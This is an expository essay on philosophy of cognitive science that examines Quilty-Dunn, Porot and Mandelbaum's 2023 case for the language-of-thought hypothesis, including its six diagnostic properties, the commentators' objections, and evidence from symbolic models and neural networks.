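# "The Best Game in Town": Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's case for the language of thought

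## From "the only game in town" to "the best game in town"

The language-of-thought hypothesis (LoTH) is the claim that at least some thinking is computation over mental symbols that combine by rules into sentence-like structures. A system of such symbols is a language of thought (LoT). William of Ockham worked out a version of the idea in the fourteenth century, and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue that the case for the hypothesis has grown stronger since 1975, and that it now explains the evidence on a wide variety of mental abilities better than its rivals do.

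Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum are philosophers who work closely with experimental psychology. Their article was published online in December 2022 and in volume 46 (2023) of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long "target articles" with commentaries by other researchers and the authors' reply. This one drew 30 commentaries.

### Representations and their formats

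A mental representation is an item in the mind that has a meaning. It may stand for a thing, as a name does, or be true or false, as a sentence is. Fodor used such items to explain belief and desire. On his account, someone who believes that whales are mammals stands in a certain relation to a mental sentence with that meaning, and someone who hopes that they are stands in a different relation to the same sentence.

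Format is the way a representation carries its content. Suppose a red dog is east of a pond. One person writes "The red dog is east of the pond", another paints the scene, and a third marks the dog's position on a map. The sentence, painting and map carry much of the same information in different formats.

All of them have parts whose arrangement matters. "The pond is east of the red dog" has the same words as the original sentence but a different meaning. Moving the marker on the map changes where the map places the dog. This is called compositionality: the meaning of a complex representation is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Paintings are arguably compositional too, since what a painting shows depends on what its patches show and where they lie. But a painting can't be divided the way a sentence can. As Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) point out in *The Language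 of Thought Hypothesis*, one can easily remove the word "red" from the phrase "a red dog", whereas the part of a picture that shows the red also shows the dog's shape.

### Fodor's argument from the available theories

In the 1950s and 1960s psychologists were turning away from behaviourism, which had tried to explain behaviour without inner representations, and were using mental representations in explanations of all kinds. Fodor thought this tacitly committed them to a language of thought. In vision, for example, the visual system estimates shape, size and distance from the light that strikes the retina. Researchers in a tradition that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz model this as an unconscious inference, and an inference needs something to represent its premises and conclusion. Fodor argued similarly about decision-making and understanding speech.

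The general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out with Fodor's own phrases, goes like this:

1. The only "remotely plausible" models of cognition are computational.
2. Computation presupposes a medium of representation, and in particular a language-like one.
3. Remotely plausible theories "are better than no theories at all".
4. So we are "provisionally committed" to a language of thought.

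Fodor (2006), a reprint of the chapter "First Approximations" from *The Language of Thought*, opens with the line "I'm the only president you've got". In the same spirit, it argues that we should keep the language of thought hypothesis while it has no rival. This argument is more cautious than the slogan "the only game in town" suggests, because it rests on the psychology of the day and a better theory could have overturned it.

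The second step is the doubtful one. Computation needs a medium, but paintings and maps are media too, and nothing in the idea of computation requires the medium to be sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* also cautions that one might accept that representations figure in perception and animal navigation and still doubt that they figure in high-level human thought.

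In the 1980s, connectionist networks emerged as a rival to the language of thought. These networks, in which simple units pass activation to one another, seemed to offer a way to model intelligent behaviour without mental sentences. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that a language of thought was still the only plausible explanation, and they based much of their case on two features of thought.

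One is productivity, the capacity to produce, in principle, infinitely many distinct representations. A traffic light can produce only three. People seem to be productive, since anyone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite head can't store infinitely many separate symbols, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that it must build complex symbols from a finite stock, using rules that can be applied again to their own output. One objection is that nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts. Defenders reply that short lives and small memories limit performance, while the underlying competence is unbounded. But then they are trying to explain an idealisation that no one has observed.

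The other is systematicity, which doesn't depend on infinity. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. In general, a thinker who can represent that *a* bears some relation *R* to *b* can also represent that *b* bears *R* to *a*. We would expect this if both thoughts have the same parts and the same structure, with the parts in different places. The argument's weak point is its evidence, which comes mostly from introspection and from what people can say and understand. Infants and animals provide neither, though Fodor and Pylyshyn had a version of the argument for them, about which relations a creature can *learn*. Some critics, including Daniel Dennett, think that Fodor and Pylyshyn greatly exaggerated how systematic thought is.

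### Why "only" gave way to "best"

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give a different, shorter version of the "only game" argument. They note that classic defences of LoTH, such as Fodor (1987) and Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), often equated it with the view that mental representations have structure. Computational explanations can't succeed unless mental representations have some sort of structure. Together, these claims imply that LoTH is true if a computational psychology is possible at all, which leaves no room for a rival. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suspect the equation seemed natural because the main alternatives at the time were networks with no structured representations, so LoTH was the only main contender that had them.

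In 1975 Fodor was betting on the theories then available, while the reconstructed argument comes close to settling the matter by definition. Both arguments fail because they move from the need for *some* structured medium to the conclusion that the medium is sentence-like.

There are plenty of other structured media. People can rotate an object in imagination or scan across a scene they are picturing. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that explaining these abilities requires structured representations, at least some of which are iconic, meaning picture-like. Psychologists have also proposed mental maps (Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats navigate by them) and analog magnitudes, which represent an amount with an inner quantity that grows with it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list more formats and say they are "happy to let a thousand representational formats bloom".

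Fodor could have accepted most of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passage in his 1975 book suggests that images exist alongside mental sentences and interact with them. So when Quilty-Dunn and colleagues write that LoTH "never really was" the only game in town, they disagree more with the slogan than with Fodor's own views.

Because LoTH has real rivals, the case for it has to be comparative. It becomes an inference to the best explanation, favoring the format whose predictions best fit what people, infants and animals do. As Porot and Mandelbaum describe the method, the defender of LoTH compares an LoT explanation of each piece of evidence directly with the others in the literature, and doesn't have to assume that it is the only possible one. Compositionality alone can't decide these comparisons, because maps arguably have it too. "The Best Game in Town" therefore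 describes LoTs by six properties that are more specific than compositionality, and argues that these tend to occur together.

The language of thought has a different rival in each field. In perception, it is the picture-like format. In fast, automatic thinking (which psychologists call System 1), it is association, the linking of ideas through repeated pairing. In computational modelling, it is the deep neural network. Calling the language of thought "best" therefore involves a separate comparison with each rival, and success in one doesn't carry over to another. For example, evidence that a visual representation is unlike a picture does little to show whether some network could produce it. Still, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum think that the same kind of format does well against quite different rivals, and they count this as a virtue in itself.

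They also mostly set aside the long-standing arguments for LoTH from linguistics and turn to harder cases, namely mid-level vision, creatures without language, and System 1. If LoTs turn up even there, they reason, one should be optimistic about finding them throughout much of the mind. This seems fair, since a language-like format in a talking adult's deliberate reasoning might simply be inner speech, an explanation that isn't available for a baboon. But each further system would still need its own evidence.

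### How much the thesis covers

The article's statements of its thesis vary in strength. The introduction calls LoTH "indispensable to a computational account of the mind" and adds that contemporary cognitive science presupposes it, which sounds close to the older claim that LoTH is the only game in town. The conclusion claims only that many representational formats, across many cognitive systems, are LoTs, which Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call a "somewhat modest" claim. They explicitly deny that all perception and thought works this way, and they accept associations and icons as well. Their evidence could support only the modest version, since a survey of favourable cases can show that LoTs are common but not that every computational psychology needs them.

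The later encyclopedia entry also varies in how much it claims. Porot and Mandelbaum write that contemporary defenders treat LoTH as a "working hypothesis", one of many possible competing views of how the mind is organised. Yet their opening definition says that "most of what we call 'thinking'" consists of inferences over sentences in an LoT, which is a much stronger claim than "many formats in many systems". They have clearly moved away from the older picture on the number of languages. Early writers tended to discuss *the* language of thought, perhaps a single one shared by all thinking creatures. Porot and Mandelbaum expect several. A grey parrot, a one-year-old child and the adult visual system might each use a different LoT, with its own basic concepts and syntax.

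Three commitments that readers often associate with Fodor are absent from the 2023 thesis.

The most notorious is his nativism, the doctrine that our basic concepts are innate. Fodor assumed that one could learn a concept only by framing a hypothesis about it and testing it. To learn a concept that applies to things that are green or triangular, one would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to exactly those things. But to frame that hypothesis one must already be able to think *green or triangular*, and so must already have the concept. He concluded that concepts are unlearned, even CARBURETOR. By "innate" he meant only "unlearned", and he granted that nobody can think about carburettors at birth or without the right experience. The usual reply is that there are other ways to learn. In their response to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not claim radical nativism. They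 lean towards the view that infants start with some built-in knowledge of things like objects, and leave open that children learn many other concepts.

The thesis also doesn't require thought to have the structure of English or any other natural language. An LoT is closer to the formal languages of logic or a computer's machine language, and some formal languages look nothing like speech. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum even say that readers who grant that an important class of mental representations has many or all of the six properties needn't quibble about the comparison with natural language.

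The hypothesis also doesn't require full systematicity or productivity. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum think that these were good arguments for LoTH, and that a format with both in full would be very good evidence of an LoT, but they allow that some LoTs may have neither in full. A simple LoT might lack rules that apply to their own output, and so be able to form only a limited stock of sentences. The authors can cite Fodor for this, since in 1987 he called each of the two "a contingent feature of thought". But systematicity gave the old hypothesis a definite prediction about any mind that had an LoT, and without it such predictions have to come from the six properties.

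"The Best Game in Town" names several groups of opponents and describes them all as reductionists. Some want to explain the mind directly in terms of the brain, and some reject mental representations. Others hold that whatever looks like an LoT is really natural language, association or the processing of a neural network. The last of these views is the most prominent now. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's example is a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who took the success of deep learning to cast serious doubt on whether understanding a sentence requires anything like internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference. To count as an opponent, someone must think that *all* apparently LoT-like cognition reduces to things like associations or networks. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum believe in associations themselves and grant that networks may model parts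 of the mind.

That opponent is a convenient choice because one solid case of an LoT that resists reduction is enough to refute a claim about all cases, while "many formats across many systems" needs many solid cases to support it. The choice also leaves out pluralists who accept LoTs but think they are less widespread than the article suggests. The philosopher Ned Block takes something like this position about vision in his commentary. He accepts an LoT-like format in visual working memory, the short-term store for what one has just seen, but argues that perception itself represents objects iconically. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that even if they conceded his view of perception, there would still be LoT-like representations in visual cognition, though they think there is evidence for them in perception too.

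## The six properties and the claim that they cluster

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues propose six properties for identifying a language of thought (LoT), whether in vision or in a baboon. A typical LoT has discrete constituents, which stay the same in different roles (role-filler independence) and can form predicate-argument structures. It also has logical operators, its representations are freely available for inference (inferential promiscuity), and its content can be abstract. They want the list to keep the spirit of Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, on which thinking operates on the structure of symbols, and to tie it more closely to current experiments.

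### What each property requires

A format has discrete constituents if separate parts of a representation stand for an individual and for each of its features. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave every other word in place, but an icon of a pink square can't be divided this way. Constituents also have to combine into a larger representation and stay separate inside it. In their reply to the commentaries, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum describe someone with one mental map of Brooklyn and another of St. Louis. The two maps exist independently, but they aren't parts of a larger representation, so they aren't constituents.

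Role-filler independence means that parts can fill different roles without changing, and that the roles stay the same whatever fills them. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" share the role of agent, though a different person fills it in each. JOHN (capitals mark mental symbols) is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved. A representation can have discrete constituents without having this property. The set {JOHN, LOVES, MARY} has three constituents but no roles, so it doesn't specify who loves whom. Maps lack the property because a tree marker represents both that something is a tree and where it is, so moving the marker changes part of what the marker itself means.

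Some neural networks bind a filler to a role with a tensor product. The network represents the role and the filler as lists of numbers, and multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Suppose the agent role is (2, 5) and JOHN is (3, 1). The product is then a grid with rows (6, 2) and (15, 5). For "John loves Mary", the network makes another grid for MARY as the one loved, and adds the two grids. It can recover JOHN from the total, but JOHN isn't a part of the total the way "John" is a part of the sentence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that such networks simulate compositionality without preserving the original elements.

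The philosophers of science Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery object in their commentary that this verdict relies on a notion of sameness that nobody has defined. They think the standard is strict for networks and lax for people, since a person who misremembers one object's colour as another's already counts as showing role-filler independence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that such errors count only when vision has joined the features correctly and a feature then moves to another object in memory. Someone who glimpses a blue square and a red circle may report a blue circle and a red square because the visual system joined the features wrongly, and that error would not be evidence about roles. This distinction gives experimenters something to test, though it doesn't provide a general criterion for when two occurrences are the same symbol.

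The psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts that human thought has role-filler independence, even where that claim looks most secure. He cites an experiment in which people had to work out, without help from language, that they should sort items by who was acting and who was acted on. About 40% failed in the time allowed. Those who succeeded extended the rule more readily to items that resembled the training examples or a typical agent. Lupyan infers that some agents are better agents than others, which would be odd if the role were independent of its fillers. This would be a weak refutation on its own, because a category can have typical and untypical members while its symbol stays fixed.

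A representation has predicate-argument structure when it applies a predicate to an argument, so that the result can be true or false. TALL(MARY), for example, is true if Mary is tall. A picture of Mary can be more or less accurate, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that pictures and maps often, and perhaps always, lack this structure. They also require the structure to be in the representation itself. A single node in a very simple network could express the proposition that Mary is tall, but no part of the node would stand for Mary or for being tall.

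Logical operators are symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF. A photograph can show an empty cup, but no part of it means NOT. A mind that has logical operators can infer B from A-OR-B and NOT-A by a rule that doesn't depend on what A and B are about. A and B could even be maps, or symbols with no parts, so having operators doesn't show that the rest of the format is sentence-like.

Inferential promiscuity requires that a mind be able to use a representation in inference automatically and without natural language. "Automatically" means that the rules of inference are built into how the mind works, so the thinker needn't represent them and can't intervene in their operation. A smoke detector's internal state carries the information that there is smoke, but it isn't inferentially promiscuous, because all it can do is set off the alarm.

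The last property is abstract content. The symbol BOTTLE, for example, represents bottles without specifying their shape or colour, whereas a drawing of a bottle has to give it some shape. The link to LoTs is looser here, because an LoT whose symbols all concerned visible features is logically possible. But nothing about word-like symbols limits them to what can be perceived, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect many LoTs to have abstract content. They also think discrete symbols are a natural way to carry such content.

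### What clustering means

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that "many, perhaps all" of the six properties are unnecessary for a format to count as an LoT, and that other formats may share some of them. They treat each property as a "(somewhat) independent" axis along which a format can be more or less like an LoT.

"The Best Game in Town" claims that the six properties should cluster if LoTs are a natural kind, meaning a grouping found in nature rather than one we draw for convenience. A system that has one of the properties should then be more likely than systems in general to have any of the others. The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who called such groupings homeostatic property clusters. Biological species are the standard example. Their members share many traits because they share genes that evolution has kept similar.

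Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the clustering claim makes a risky prediction, because the evidence for one property can be very different from the evidence for another. An experiment on whether people forget an object's colour and its orientation separately has no obvious connection with one on whether infants register that a ball has become a face. If researchers keep finding both kinds of evidence for the same representations, that needs explaining.

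Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum briefly explain the clustering by saying that each property adds to the expressive power of abstract, domain-general thought (thought that can be about anything), so it would be advantageous for the properties to evolve together. This explanation fits deliberate reasoning better than vision, which is specialised. For vision, they add that perception passes information to thought, so the two need formats that can interface. The philosopher David Pereplyotchik replies that trained networks routinely turn one format into a quite different one, as when they map faces to names. If he is right, the need to communicate with thought does little to explain why perception would be LoT-like.

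Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also allow that the six properties may fall into smaller groups. Logical operators and the use of abstract logical contents in inference might form a "logic" subcluster, and predicate-argument structure, role-filler independence and abstract content a "predication" subcluster. LoTs would then be a genus with these subclusters as its species. This is a sensible possibility, but if it is right, finding predication in a system might do little to raise the chance that the system also has NOT and OR.

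### What a count would look like

Suppose there are 100 representational systems, and that properties A and B each occur in 30 of them. If the properties are independent, we should expect 9 systems (30% of 30%) to have both. If they cluster, we should expect more. The table compares independence with one possible degree of clustering. All the numbers are invented.

| Systems that have | If A and B are independent | If A and B cluster |
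|---|---|---|
| both properties | 9 | 20 |
| only A | 21 | 10 |
| only B | 21 | 10 |
| neither | 49 | 60 |

In the left-hand column, 30% of the systems with A also have B, the same as the overall rate of B. In the right-hand column, 67% do. But a researcher who looked only for systems with both properties would find some in either case. Nine well-documented examples could make an impressive review article even if the properties were completely independent.

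So a direct test needs all four rows. Researchers would have to choose systems without regard to how LoT-like they seem, check each one for each property, and record absent properties separately from untested ones. As far as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know, for example, nobody has studied whether object files, the representations that vision uses to track objects, can contain logical operators.

"The Best Game in Town" doesn't contain such a count. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum do start from systems that psychologists had identified for other reasons, and they favour ones that don't look language-like, which guards a little against picking easy cases. They also accept that the mind contains icons and associations, some of which would presumably belong in the bottom row. But they don't count these, so nobody can compare the co-occurrences they report with a background rate.

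Even the number of properties in each case is open to dispute. Attah and Machery find four of the six in object files, the most they find in any domain, and only three in implicit attitudes (people's automatic evaluations of others). Quilty-Dunn and colleagues could claim a fifth for object files, since they argue that infants use them in physical reasoning, which would count as inferential promiscuity. They could also claim five for implicit attitudes. They name only predicate-argument structure, logical operators and inferential promiscuity, but on their definitions predicate-argument structure implies two more of the six.

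### Links that hold by definition

That last calculation shows why counting properties can mislead. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually take predicate-argument structure to require both discrete constituents and role-filler independence. They also take logical operators to require role-filler independence, because NOT has to be the same symbol whatever it negates, and they describe the operators themselves as discrete constituents. So at least four of the 15 pairs among the six properties contain one property that requires the other by definition, and finding those two together is not a discovery.

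The philosopher Alex Madva presses this point in his commentary. If B requires A, he says, it is trivial to predict A wherever there is B, and "only slightly less trivial" to predict B alongside A more often than chance. An example shows why he is right about the second prediction. Suppose 60 of the 100 systems have discrete constituents and 30 have predicate-argument structure. Because predicate-argument structure requires discrete constituents, all 30 must be among the 60. So half of the systems with discrete constituents have predicate-argument structure, compared with 30% of all systems. The clustering claim predicts this increase, but the increase follows from the requirement alone, so we learn nothing about minds from it.

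The other pairs are the informative ones, such as predicate-argument structure with abstract content, or discrete constituents with inferential promiscuity. But we would expect the properties in even some of these pairs to occur together anyway, since a mind with logical operators presumably has them in order to draw inferences.

In reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that Boyd allowed some properties in a cluster to favour the presence of others directly, with no further mechanism. That may save the claim that LoTs are a natural kind, but it doesn't restore the evidential value of the pairs of properties that go together by definition.

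Pereplyotchik asks a related question about what would count against clustering, and whether finding only half of the properties in musical cognition would refute it. It wouldn't, because a claim about probabilities is compatible with any single exception. Refuting it would take data on how often the properties occur together, which nobody has measured. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer the general charge that their view is empty by pointing out that their evidence could have gone the other way. For example, they cite experiments in which people forgot an object's colour and its orientation separately, but the two might always have faded from memory together. This is a good answer about discrete constituents, but it doesn't address clustering.

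The philosopher Ronald Planer proposes using signalling games to investigate whether, and under what conditions, the six properties cluster, without surveying every mind. In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts on it. The sender and receiver can be two mechanisms inside one brain, and simulations can show what sorts of signals evolve between them. Simulations would also record cases where the properties fail to cluster, which the survey of real minds lacks.

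### Signs of an LoT, or what an LoT is

Sam Whitman McGrath, Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman ask in the title of their commentary whether the six properties are "the footprints or the bear itself". If they are the footprints, the properties are diagnostic signs of an underlying format, which causes them to occur together. If they are the bear, the properties are constitutive, meaning that to be an LoT just is to have some or all of them.

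McGrath and colleagues argue that the properties can't be both diagnostic and constitutive of an LoT, because the two views have different consequences. If the properties are diagnostic, something must keep them together, and until someone says what it is, we can predict only that they co-occur more often than their definitions alone would produce. If they are constitutive, there is no hidden cause to find and no prediction about co-occurrence to test. A neural network that showed all six would thereby have an LoT on the constitutive view, but might not on the diagnostic view.

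Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that they were unclear about why the six properties cluster, and say this was because they are unsure. Sometimes they suspect that the properties go together because having them is what it is to be a language. At other times they think that all six make general reasoning efficient, or are even necessary for it, and in "dark moods" they suspect that recursion, the use of rules that apply to their own output, is the real core. Their working hypothesis is that the properties are "diagnostic rather than criterial" and that there is a deeper reason for the clustering. They think the list very likely mixes features of the underlying mechanism, perhaps including discrete constituents, with its effects, such as inferential promiscuity.

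Researchers can reasonably start investigating a kind before they know what unifies it. Doctors grouped symptoms into diseases long before they knew the causes, but they first had to notice that the symptoms occurred together. Whether the six properties occur together is still in question, so for now the diagnostic reading assumes, without confirmation, that a mechanism exists.

The psychologist Jan De Houwer proposes that the deeper property is specifying how things are related, as in "A causes B". He agrees that much thinking uses language-like representations but would define them by this feature alone. He argues that such a representation needs separate elements and roles, since A may be the cause or the effect, and that it can be true or false. He adds that it allows for logical operators, inferential promiscuity and abstract content. A single property that required all six would easily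 explain why they cluster, but De Houwer's argument shows at most that specifying relations requires three of them and makes the other three possible.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that even a representation with no parts can have relational content. In the right signalling system, a lantern can mean that the British are approaching the shore. De Houwer presumably wants the representation to make the relation explicit. But to explain what that involves, one needs a predicate with several argument places, and the same relation has to be able to hold between different things. These requirements are two of the six properties, predicate-argument structure and role-filler independence, so relations don't look more basic than the properties De Houwer hoped to derive from them.

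### Whether six properties are enough

By contrast, the philosopher of neuroscience Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) that even all six properties together, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe them, aren't enough to make a format language-like. He thinks such a format needs at least constituents that work like subjects and predicates, combinations of these that work like simple sentences, and combinations of those that work like complex sentences.

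He says four of the properties don't require a language-like format, however they are interpreted. A picture made of pictograms has discrete constituents. Any system that can perform the same operation whatever its input represents has a kind of role-filler independence. Any format can be used in inference, though how freely depends partly on the rest of the system. Artificial neural networks can represent abstract contents. The other two properties are ambiguous. "Predicate-argument structure" might mean only that the mind binds a representation of a property to a representation of an object, which doesn't require a sentence-like format. "Logical operators" might mean only that a system performs operations equivalent to NOT and OR, as quite simple networks do.

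Quilty-Dunn and colleagues already grant that other formats may share some of the properties, so the first part of this objection only slightly weakens their case. Whether the claim about all six together holds depends on how strictly one reads the properties. On a strict reading, predicate-argument structure requires a predicate and an argument as separate parts of something that can be true or false, and logical operators are symbols that combine with other representations. A format that used such operators to join such predications would meet Piccinini's own minimum.

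Piccinini's objection is stronger when he turns to the evidence. People can keep track of an object while it changes colour, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count this as part of the evidence for predicate-argument structure in vision. Piccinini replies that merely binding properties to objects would also explain this. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept the general principle. In answer to a similar complaint from the philosophers Adina Roskies and Colin Allen, they say that binding alone doesn't show discrete constituents, a predicate applied to an explicit argument, or role-filler independence, so each needs its own evidence.

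Attah and Machery likewise argue that even if an LoT would very likely produce a given property, observing the property supports an LoT only to the extent that other formats would be less likely to produce it. Suppose that 90% of LoTs and 45% of other formats would pass some test. Passing it would then only double the odds that a format is an LoT. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues respond that a critic should say which other format explains a particular result, and give evidence for it. That is a fair demand when comparing explanations of a result, but it doesn't establish what share of other formats would pass the test. That share would be lower if passing required having the property in a strict sense.

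## Evidence from computational models and neural networks

Many theorists think advances in artificial intelligence are sufficient evidence against LoTH. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that symbolic models of the mind have also advanced and sometimes match human performance better than neural networks do. Their main example is the probabilistic language of thought (PLoT), a type of computer model that makes probabilistic inferences over symbolic expressions.

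### How a PLoT learns a concept

A probabilistic language of thought (PLoT) model starts with primitive symbols, such as BLUE, GREEN and OR, and recursive rules for combining them into expressions. Each expression is a hypothesis about what a new word means. The model initially assigns higher probability to shorter expressions, then shifts probability towards those that fit the examples it is given. It allows for some noise, so one example that doesn't fit an expression makes that expression less probable without ruling it out.

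Piantadosi and colleagues (2016) taught people concepts such as "wudsy", an invented word for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Suppose a probabilistic language-of-thought (PLoT) model compares the hypothesis BLUE, which has one symbol, with TALLEST(BLUE OR GREEN), which has four. If each extra symbol halves a hypothesis's starting probability, BLUE starts out 8 times as probable. Suppose also that the model's assumed error rate for labels is one in ten.

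The first group contains a tall blue object, a short green one and a red one, and only the blue one is a wudsy. Both hypotheses fit these labels, so BLUE stays ahead by 8 to 1. In the next group, the green object is taller than the blue one and is the only wudsy. BLUE gets two of these labels wrong, while the longer hypothesis gets them all right. Each of those two labels favours the longer hypothesis by 9 to 1 (0.9 against 0.1). Together they favour it by 81 to 1, which overturns BLUE's lead and puts the longer hypothesis ahead by about 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how such a model can learn a fairly complex concept from very few examples.

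Piantadosi and colleagues built several models and compared them with the human data. The models that fit worst had no built-in connectives and represented only basic features, similarity to remembered examples, or a bias towards one answer. Models with a single connective, such as NAND ("not both"), fit better. Those with a full set (AND, OR, NOT, IF, and IF AND ONLY IF) fit better still, and adding quantifiers, symbols like ALL and SOME, gave the best match.

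NAND can express everything the full set can. "A or B", for example, becomes (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B). So a NAND model and a full-set model can learn the same Boolean concepts, but differ in which ones need long expressions. The full set's better fit therefore suggests which concepts people find simple. It is weaker evidence that people need a symbolic language at all, because most of the models compared used symbolic languages and the others were crude. The learners could also have reasoned in English rather than in a language of thought.

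### Shapes with short descriptions

Other researchers have built PLoTs for geometry. The primitives in Sablé-Meyer and colleagues' (2021) language are drawing operations, so every shape has a shortest description. People looked at a shape for as long as they needed, then picked it out after a brief delay. The longer the shape's shortest description, the longer they took both to encode and to recognise it. Amalric and colleagues (2017) had used a similar language to predict the errors people made when guessing where the next dot in a sequence would appear.

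In a second 2021 study, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults to find the odd shape out in a group. The Himba adults had no formal education and no words for geometric shapes. A model that encoded each shape as a list of discrete geometric properties matched the participants' performance better than several deep neural networks (DNNs) did. Because the pattern held for the Himba, neither schooling nor vocabulary can fully explain it.

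Both results bear on discrete constituents and abstract content. Piccinini doubts that they show a language-like format. He notes that in this line of research, preschoolers and adults without Western-style schooling perform between monkeys and schooled adults. He guesses that practice with regular patterns leads the brain to build a compressed sensorimotor code. Such a code need not have subjects and predicates, so it is a possible alternative to a language-like format.

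Neural networks have also become more human-like on geometric tasks. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) describes a network that behaved like a monkey on the odd-shape task after standard training, but like a person after training on distances between geometric features. This success is limited because the training supplied much of the geometry. Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, then tested whether large pre-trained networks share people's sensitivity to a shape's complexity, its regularity, and its parts and relations. These networks were more human-like than the cognitive scientists' earlier results had suggested, so the 2021 comparison no longer counts against neural networks in general. But we can't tell from human-like answers whether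 a network manages without an LoT or has learned something like one.

### From a model to the mind

In their commentary, Thomas Griffiths, Sreejan Kumar and R. Thomas McCoy object that a PLoT describes what people compute but doesn't show how. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the representations and steps it uses to solve it. Their example is learning a straight-line relationship between two quantities. One learner might consider many possible lines and update the probability of each, while another might be a small neural network that adjusts its connections a few times in response to the data. Under suitable assumptions the two give the same answers, even though the network never represents a set of candidate lines. They argue that the success of PLoTs likewise shows that logical formulas are useful for describing how people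 generalise, but leaves open whether people have such formulas in their heads.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept the general point but deny drawing the inference. They say they cite PLoTs to show that symbolic models aren't obsolete, and that most of their case rests on experiments. This is a slight retreat, because "The Best Game in Town" does say that Bayesian psychology provides evidence that we learn complex concepts by making inductions over an LoT. The geometry results support their case better, because the time people take depends on description length, a formal property of the PLoT. Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy themselves recommend using response times and errors to narrow down the possible algorithms. Still, another compressed code would predict the same times if it made the same shapes easy.

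In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, the philosopher David Chalmers splits LoTH into two claims. The representational claim is that thought involves sentence-like representations, so that BIDEN and PRESIDENT combine into BIDEN IS PRESIDENT, and BIDEN can recur in other judgements. The computational claim adds that these symbols are the basic units of computation, the items to which the mind's algorithms apply. In most neural networks the basic units are simulated neurons, and a representation such as BIDEN is spread over many of them. A network can therefore satisfy the representational claim while violating the computational one, and Chalmers thinks that today's language models arguably do. He accepts the representational claim but objects that "The Best Game in Town" defends only this claim, when the real dispute has been over the computational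 one.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that at least four of their six properties concern how representations combine to yield new ones, and that combining representations is a form of computation. They add that, on their reading, experiments by psychologists show people using LoT sentences in real time, for instance to track objects. They say it doesn't matter whether simpler units carry out these operations. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the mind might contain LoT sentences without using them. But it doesn't defend the computational claim as Chalmers defines it, because it allows the basic steps of computation to occur below the level of symbols. The 2023 thesis is therefore weaker than the one Chalmers finds in Fodor, and a neural network could satisfy it.

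A mind might also use symbols and networks for different jobs. In *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider the LoT sentence BEAT(ALICE, BART, TUG-OF-WAR). Recognising Alice is a job that a neural network could do. Most people would also infer that Alice is stronger than Bart and that they weren't playing in mid-air, which takes a probabilistic model of the world. Oved and colleagues conclude that these graded processes will usually mask the categorical behaviour that people expect from an LoT. If so, failing to find such behaviour is weak evidence against LoTH, but the hypothesis also becomes harder to test by itself.

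### What networks lacked in 2022

When the target article appeared, researchers comparing DNNs with human vision mostly used convolutional networks, which learn to label images. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argued that these networks captured little about objects or global shape. Baker and colleagues (2020), for example, trained three of them to tell circles from squares and found that they relied on local edges. The networks classified a circle with a jagged outline as a square, and a square made of small curves as a circle. Conwell and Ullman (2022) found that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon". This failure concerns role-filler independence, since the relation IN should stay the same whichever objects it relates.

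Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum did not claim that neural networks are limited in principle, since these networks can approximate practically any function. They also declined to guess what the field would look like even a year later. This was wise, because the failures they cited were in image classifiers of the 2010s and an image generator from 2022, and provide little evidence about the systems of 2026.

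Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's more lasting proposal is to compare networks and people in competence as well as performance. Performance is what a system does on a task, and competence is the underlying capacity that produces it. A child who has memorised the times tables up to 12 and a child who can multiply may get the same marks on a test that stops at 12. The article cites a study of 29 deep neural networks in which the networks that classified images better were less similar to the hierarchical organisation of human vision. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predicted that networks would keep approaching human performance, but that without LoT-like representations of objects and relations they would not share the core competences of human vision.

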